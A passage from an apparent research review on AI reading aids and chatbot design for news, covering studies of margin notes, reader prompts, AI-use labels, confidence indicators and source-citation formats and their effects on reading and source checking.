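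In the third experiment, 32 people tried six kinds of note on passages they had selected. These ranged from summaries written by the AI to notes readers wrote entirely themselves. In between, readers filled in blanks in an AI summary, typed a question for the AI, answered a practice question from it, or wrote a note and got feedback from the AI. Median mental demand was lowest for the AI-written summaries, at 11.5 out of 100, compared with 61 for unaided notes and a high of 70.5 for notes with feedback.

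The extra work did not clearly improve test scores. People got a median of 4 out of 6 questions right after reading ready-made summaries and 5 after every other kind of note, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). A result this close leaves some doubt about the summaries, though Joshi and Vogel also found no significant differences when they delayed the test by 24 hours or when they used harder texts with a 12-point test.

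Like the school experiment on note-taking, this research had no group that read without notes. Everyone had to make or receive three notes, so the results can't show whether any kind of margin note is better than none.

### Attention to the text or satisfaction with reading

None of the three studies reports where readers looked or how they scrolled. Marvista's records come closest, because its focus mode registers which paragraph is open. In sessions using this mode, people went through 64% of the article on average. But in 29 of the roughly 120 sessions they opened no paragraphs, and in 12 of those they clicked "Finish" and went straight to the summary. In the remaining sessions, people went through roughly 85% of the text on average.

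Chen and colleagues placed the summary at the end partly to discourage over-reliance, but a reader who wants to skip the article can press the button. Some of the 12 sessions may have been return visits to an article the person had already read, since people opened each article about twice on average. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether people would have read more or less on the ordinary website.

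People's reason for reading seems to have greatly affected how long they spent on an article. Participants in the first Marvista study spent 5.2 minutes per 1,000 words when they used no filter. The five who returned for the follow-up knew they would have to write about the articles, and they spent 16.4 minutes per 1,000 words. That time may include some of the writing, and volunteers may be keener than average. Still, the threefold difference suggests that giving people a task might affect their attention more than dimming paragraphs does.

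In the CoNewsReader experiment, reading time did not differ significantly between the two versions, though the eight-minute limit may have left little room for a difference. The total also combines time spent on the post, the comments and the AI's key points, so a student could have read the post less carefully without changing the total. Students rated their own concentration higher with CoNewsReader (5.96 out of 7, against 5.33), but these ratings don't measure what they read.

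The extra time spent with the margin notes is also ambiguous evidence of attention. The extra 39 seconds for three notes is 13 seconds each, and some of that must have gone on selecting text and waiting for the AI. The location of the notes is better evidence. The AI tended to choose passages near the beginning, while people chose passages from throughout the text, so they must at least have looked at the later paragraphs. One participant said that generating summaries one at a time meant having "to actually read the document". This is a sign of greater attention, though it did not lead to better test scores.

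*GenAIReading* (2025) used eye tracking to record how long people looked at a story and at the AI-generated summaries and images beside it. Some readers used all the extra material, while others showed little interest in the text summary. The same method could show whether margin notes make people look at a news article for longer, or whether people mainly read the notes.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* separates the time people spent on articles from the time they spent on search pages, where the AI answers appeared. People with AI answers spent 81 more seconds in total, but only 19 of those seconds were on articles, a 6.4% increase in article time. The rest were on the search pages. If a tool puts AI text and the article on the same page, total time on the page would not show how much of it people spent on the article.

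### Readers in a hurry

Someone who asks a chatbot because it is quick has little reason to switch to a tool that requires selecting passages and answering questions. Marvista's usage records support this. People kept focus mode on 92% of the time, but it was on by default. They took notes, highlighted text and requested questions only about once each per article. The time filter was the most popular aid before reading, and people spent 37.5% less time on articles with it than without a filter.

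Keeping the article on the screen doesn't have to be slow, but the faster version may encourage skimming. It replaces reading only if the tenant would otherwise have read the whole report. Hurried readers may also have been more likely to choose the filter, so the figure doesn't show that the filter made anyone read faster.

The margin notes offer a better answer to the objection, because people seem willing to do a little extra work if the AI does the rest. Most people preferred choosing passages even though it took longer. In the third experiment, participants ranked the fill-in-the-blank notes first, although these took about a minute longer than ready-made summaries (4.9 minutes against 4.0). Practice questions came second. Opinion on the summaries was divided: 19 of the 32 participants placed them in their top three, and 8 placed them last. The two most demanding kinds, unaided notes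 and notes with feedback, ranked lowest overall.

Readers may be less willing to use practice questions at home, where they have no test to prepare for. Joshi and Vogel paid their participants and offered a $5 bonus to those who scored in the top quarter on the test, which gave them a financial reason to practice.

CoNewsReader also improved the students' writing without adding significantly to their reading time. They were more inclined to use it than the ordinary page (5.42 out of 7, against 3.42), though one student preferred the plain version for relaxation. Seven of the eight people who seldom read comments enjoyed the tool but said they might use it only when they wanted information or in-depth reading. One found it made reading "monotonous and serious".

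None of these studies let participants choose between a reading tool and a chatbot used in place of the article. The closest comparison is between margin notes and the chat panel. The notes took no longer and most people preferred them, but the people using the panel also had to read the text. Someone who uses her phone to ask ChatGPT about the ruling skips the article, which saves more time than margin notes can. The prototypes are more promising for readers who already have an article open and would otherwise ask a sidebar such as Copilot.

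## Questions, labels and links meant to send readers back to the source

Marvista and similar tools help only readers who have an article open. If a reader has only a chatbot's answer, the chatbot itself has to direct them to the source, through the questions it asks, the labels on its answers or the way it shows links. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these features, mostly outside news. Several of the ideas designed for news are still only proposals.

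### Other readers' questions

Zhang and colleagues were most concerned that the immigrants in Virginia asked Copilot few questions about facts and consequences beyond the article. They suggest that a future chatbot collect such questions from locals and offer them to immigrants, and pass immigrants' questions to locals, so that neither group's interests become the standard for everyone. They also suggest that the chatbot wait until readers have explored the story a little on their own, so that it doesn't take the initiative from them.

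Suppose the tenant reads about the rent control ruling and asks what the religious exemption was. The chatbot answers, then offers two questions of the kind other readers ask. One might be about a fact, such as how Massachusetts came to ban rent control three decades ago, and the other about consequences, such as whether a cap would lead builders to put up fewer apartments. If she then asks whether to renew her lease or wait for a new petition, the chatbot would encourage her to look at several sources first, perhaps the ruling, a report quoting both campaigns and a tenants' advice service. Zhang and colleagues recommend this rather than simply favouring the article because journalists have biases too.

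The researchers did not build this chatbot, and it might not send readers back to the article, because they define both types of question as going beyond what the article says. The answers would have to come from somewhere else, most likely the chatbot. The tenant could come to understand housing policy much better without reading any more of the news report. To increase attention to the article, the chatbot would also need to offer questions that the article answers and show her the relevant passage, as Marvista does.

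*AI as Extraherics* (2024) proposes an AI that asks the reader questions. Its example for a news article is a question about how people in other countries might perceive the story. That could make readers think harder, but they can answer without looking at the text again. A factual question such as "What reason did the court give?" is less interesting but better for getting them to reread.

### Prompts during a chatbot search

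*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, Guan and Rieh, 2025) is the closest test of these ideas, though it did not involve news. Forty students at the University of Texas had up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, and took notes as if for an essay. Half of them, chosen at random, also received prompts such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" A researcher watching over Zoom sent the prompts at suitable moments, but the students believed a system generated them.

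Students who received prompts explored 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for the others (p = 0.006). They also clicked on more sources, 3.75 against 2.75, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). One prompt told students who had not fully understood something to explore Perplexity's sources or ask it a follow-up question, and they may have preferred to ask the question. Of the students with prompts, 16 (80%) pursued an idea through further questions, compared with 10 (50%) of those without. Singh and colleagues report this difference as just significant, but an exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

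The prompts broadened people's conversations with the chatbot, but it is unclear whether they led people to outside sources. Both groups had instructions to gather evidence from reliable sources, which probably raised the number of clicks even without prompts. Someone looking up a court ruling on her phone has no such instructions, so prompts might make more difference to her, or she might ignore them.

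Students who had the prompts took slightly longer on average (18.2 minutes against 16.3), but the difference was not significant. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of those who had them, so the prompts may have kept the least interested students at work. Some found them disruptive. "Sometimes they pop up when I'm already writing something," one said. Another, asked to write a summary of what they had learned, got Perplexity to summarise the topic and then summarised its summary.

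Other evidence on asking instead of telling is limited. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a pilot in which seven people wrote short essays and then either saw the logical flaws in them highlighted or discussed the flaws with a chatbot that asked questions. One participant complained that the chatbot had asked about something the next sentences answered, but added that arguing with it had helped develop the point. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of decision-making, people trusted the AI less after it asked them questions about its advice (p = 0.032), which is an improvement only if they had trusted it too much before. In the month-long headline study, guiding questions were only correlated with spotting fakes.

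### Answering before the chatbot does

A chatbot could also make people commit to a view before it replies. Everyone in the headline study by Rani and colleagues committed to a view first and still gained no lasting skill, though they might have learned even less otherwise.

People sometimes ask for a chatbot that holds back the answer. One participant in the design interviews for *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) wanted "an option to see the answer, but not from the beginning". The other participants quoted wanted hints and follow-up questions like a teacher's. They were all talking about learning to solve problems, where the purpose is to make the effort oneself.

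For news, the idea seems best suited to a chatbot in a sidebar beside the open article. The tenant could type a sentence on why the court blocked the petition, and the chatbot could compare it with the text. If she had not read anything, she would have no view to commit to and good reason to switch to a chatbot that simply answered.

### Facts for the chatbot, interpretation for the journalist

Another way to limit reliance on a chatbot is to limit which questions it answers. Hoque, Mahfuz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Designing a Question-Answering Chatbot for Online News*, interviewed six journalists in early 2023 about how they deal with readers' questions. All six valued contact with readers, and several said they had too little time for it. They liked the idea of a chatbot that would answer factual and repetitive questions and pass those that needed interpretation to journalists.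 One worried that an AI might misread her article and spread the misreading to her audience.

To find out what readers wanted, the researchers recruited 124 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read three articles, on health, politics and the environment, and wrote at least two questions about each. Half were told to imagine that the articles' authors would answer and half that a chatbot would, though nobody received a reply. The table shows how the 752 questions were classified, and a question could count in more than one row.

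| What the question sought | To the authors | To the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A short fact | 75 | 136 |
| Details | 174 | 128 |
| An explanation | 114 | 83 |
| An opinion | 51 | 18 |
| Evidence for a claim | 36 | 20 |
| A yes or no | 25 | 25 |
| Raised doubts about journalistic integrity | 49 | 24 |

Readers tended to divide the work between the chatbot and journalists the same way the journalists did, but much less neatly. They still asked the chatbot for 83 explanations and 18 opinions. If a newsroom's chatbot passed all of these on, journalists who were already short of time would receive up to about 27% of the questions readers asked it.

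Fact and interpretation are also hard to separate where the distinction matters most. One question was why holidays distort outbreak data so much. Hoque and colleagues classed it as seeking an explanation, but it has a factual answer. The tenant's question about why the court blocked the petition has one too, since the reasons are in the ruling. She needs a reporter for other questions, such as whether the campaign is likely to try again and whether its claim of an easy fix is correct.

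Hoque and colleagues suggest training a language model to sort the questions. They also suggest that a newsroom's chatbot could draw on the background research journalists collected for the article, which would be more useful to a reader who wants to check an answer. For example, if the reporter's file contained the court's ruling, the chatbot could quote it.

The last row of the table shows that readers asked the authors more questions about an article's integrity when they thought it was poor, but there was no clear sign of this with the chatbot. The researchers fear that newsrooms would lose useful criticism. However, it would be odd to ask a chatbot to defend an article it had not written. The experiment can't separate the effect of addressing a machine from that of addressing someone other than the author, so it doesn't show that people are less critical whenever they deal with a chatbot.

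### Labels on articles that AI helped to write

A label might send readers to the source by making them less sure of what they are reading. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested this with news articles that ChatGPT had rewritten from stories by outlets such as the BBC and CNN. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the results of 34. Everyone first read four articles without a label, then eight more with either a one-line statement that AI had been used or a detailed paragraph on what it had done, how humans had reviewed the text and where to report errors.

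After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. They also rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the article was. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source participants checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
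| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked more with either label, but they trusted articles less only with the detailed label, and only for lifestyle articles. For political news, trust stayed between 10.6 and 10.7 regardless of the label, while checking rose from 37% of articles to 54% with the detailed label. This looks like an attractive result for political reporting.

The rise in checking may be partly due to the order of the sessions, because the unlabelled articles always came first. Participants wrongly believed that their tokens were limited. Anyone who saved tokens early would have used more of them later, when the labels appeared, and eight people said they had used one because it was the last article. Curiosity about the topic was also a more common reason for checking than trust (22 people against 19). A "check" revealed only the original outlet's logo and a headline.

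The researchers excluded the other six participants because they had missed or not read the label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. People at home would presumably miss it more often.

In the experiment, the label was on AI-assisted articles, which readers might otherwise have assumed a journalist had written. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the news already knows that AI wrote the answer, so the same label would add nothing. A useful label would have to give information about that particular answer, such as how likely it is to be right.

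### Labels on the chatbot's own answers

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels of this kind on 5,151 American AI users. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot. Each participant saw a screenshot of one exchange about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some versions showed high or low confidence as a word or a percentage, some showed icons of sources, and some had no indicator.

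Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown a correct answer rated its accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown a wrong answer rated it 3.62. The averages were the same for high and low confidence, at 3.77 and 3.62 respectively. The researchers had attached both confidence levels to right and wrong answers alike, so an indicator that carried no information affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects are small, but a chatbot that gets a court ruling wrong could make the error slightly more believable by labelling the answer high confidence.

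A confidence label can also discourage checking. In interviews with eight AI users before the experiment, one said she would assume a very confident chatbot had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Others understood the label as the probability that the answer was right, or as the share of the answer that came from the source.

Source icons alone made no significant difference to how accurate participants thought the answer was. Participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment does not show whether icons lead people to them. The interviewees wanted supporting excerpts from the source attached to claims, preferably in a dropdown within the answer, because they found following links too much effort.

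### Previews that replace clicks

Most chatbots already provide plenty of links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine chatbots in July 2025. All nine put references within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. Twelve students then used the chatbots to answer questions and were told to judge the accuracy of the answers, but they hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%.

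Asking for sources can produce more links without making them easier to use. When *Sources of Truth* (2026) added "List your Sources." to questions about mental health, ChatGPT's average number of citations rose from 27.3 to 37.2, while Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews barely changed. Few people will work through 37 links, and some may not correspond to anything in the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that answers on two Chinese services listed 10.5 sources on average, and about 3.5 of them had no marker in the text to show what they supported.

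Two experiments isolate the effect of how a chatbot shows its links. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) randomly assigned 394 Americans to versions of a Perplexity-based chatbot that displayed sources differently or not at all. Participants chatted for at least four rounds and wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the four versions that had sources again, this time on 372 people who also had to cite at least four sources in their essays.

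In the collapsible version, the text contained clickable markers, and the list of sources stayed hidden until the reader clicked a button. The hover version showed a card with the source's title, website and a snippet when the mouse passed over a marker. The footer version put all the cards below the answer, and the sidebar version put each card beside the relevant text.

| Format | Hovers over source cards (2025) | Times a person opened a source (2026) | Seconds spent reading sources (2026) |
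|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 4.48 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 1.22 | 23 |
| Footer list | 26.7 | 2.23 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 24.0 | 2.61 | 52 |

People opened the most sources with the collapsible list, which showed them the least about each source. In the first experiment, too, they clicked more with the collapsible list (0.85 times on average) than with the hover card (0.32). A preview seems to satisfy much of the curiosity that would otherwise lead to a click. People hovered far more with the footer and sidebar, but the cards in those formats took up more of the screen, so the mouse must sometimes have crossed them on its way elsewhere.

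Participants spent little time reading sources in every version. The average for the collapsible list was 69 seconds in sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes, and a few keen readers raised that average. Participants had also watched a video on how to view the sources, which is more encouragement than most chatbot users get. People in the hover group opened a source only 1.22 times on average, although each had to cite four. They must have cited mostly pages they had never opened, based on a title and a snippet.

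The sidebar may have helped people use what they saw. An AI system scored the essays for critical thinking, and the more citations the chatbot gave, the better sidebar users scored relative to the collapsible group. Based on the published coefficients, sidebar users scored lower than the collapsible group when conversations had fewer than about 18 citations and higher when they had more. The average conversation had about 26. But the number of citations depended partly on what people asked, so more engaged users may have had both more citations and better essays.

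### Quoting the source

These results suggest that the excerpts Warren's interviewees wanted have drawbacks as well as benefits. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a review of research on how language models cite evidence, found in-line citations in 62% of studies. Quotations and highlighting go further by letting the reader see at once which words support a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a design that reveals the evidence in steps, from a citation to an excerpt, then to works the excerpt cites. For the tenant's question, this design might take her from the answer to a sentence in a news report, then to the court's ruling.

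Some evidence suggests that this would encourage checking. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging whether claims were true engaged more with evidence when it appeared in a dropdown. But if excerpts work like hover cards, they will reduce over-reliance by helping the tenant catch a wrong answer, and increase displacement by giving her less reason to open the report.

Even an accurate excerpt can mislead a reader if it leaves out who is speaking, as "easily fixable" would if it weren't attributed to the tenant advocates. A quotation should at least name the speaker, and preferably link to its place in the article.

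He and Liu's experiments can't show how much a familiar publisher's name matters, because all four formats displayed the website's name.

### What companies and publishers now offer

AI companies' agreements with publishers usually promise links. OpenAI (2025) said its partnership with the Guardian would bring the newspaper's content to ChatGPT with attribution and links, and give users "extended summaries" of its reporting. But a fuller summary gives readers less reason to follow the link. The browsing records that Chapekis and colleagues analysed suggest that links alone do little to send readers back to the source.

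*NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as generally reliable. The chatbot names the publishers it uses in each response and shares revenue with them. Vetting the sources should keep out sites that imitate local newspapers. The payments compensate publishers for lost readers but don't in themselves get anyone to read the articles.

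Some publishers are building their own AI tools. La Silla Vacía, an independent news site in Colombia, spent 12 months developing a chatbot for its archive, according to GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*. Tani (2026) reports in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that The New York Times has begun showing AI summaries to a small subset of its site search users. The summaries draw only on the paper's own journalism, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*.

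A reader who is satisfied with the summary on a publisher's own site still counts as a visitor, but she may not open the articles, even though they are one click away. The Times shows summaries to only some of its visitors. If it chose those visitors at random, it could measure how the summaries affect reading by comparing how many articles the two groups open after a search and how far down they read.
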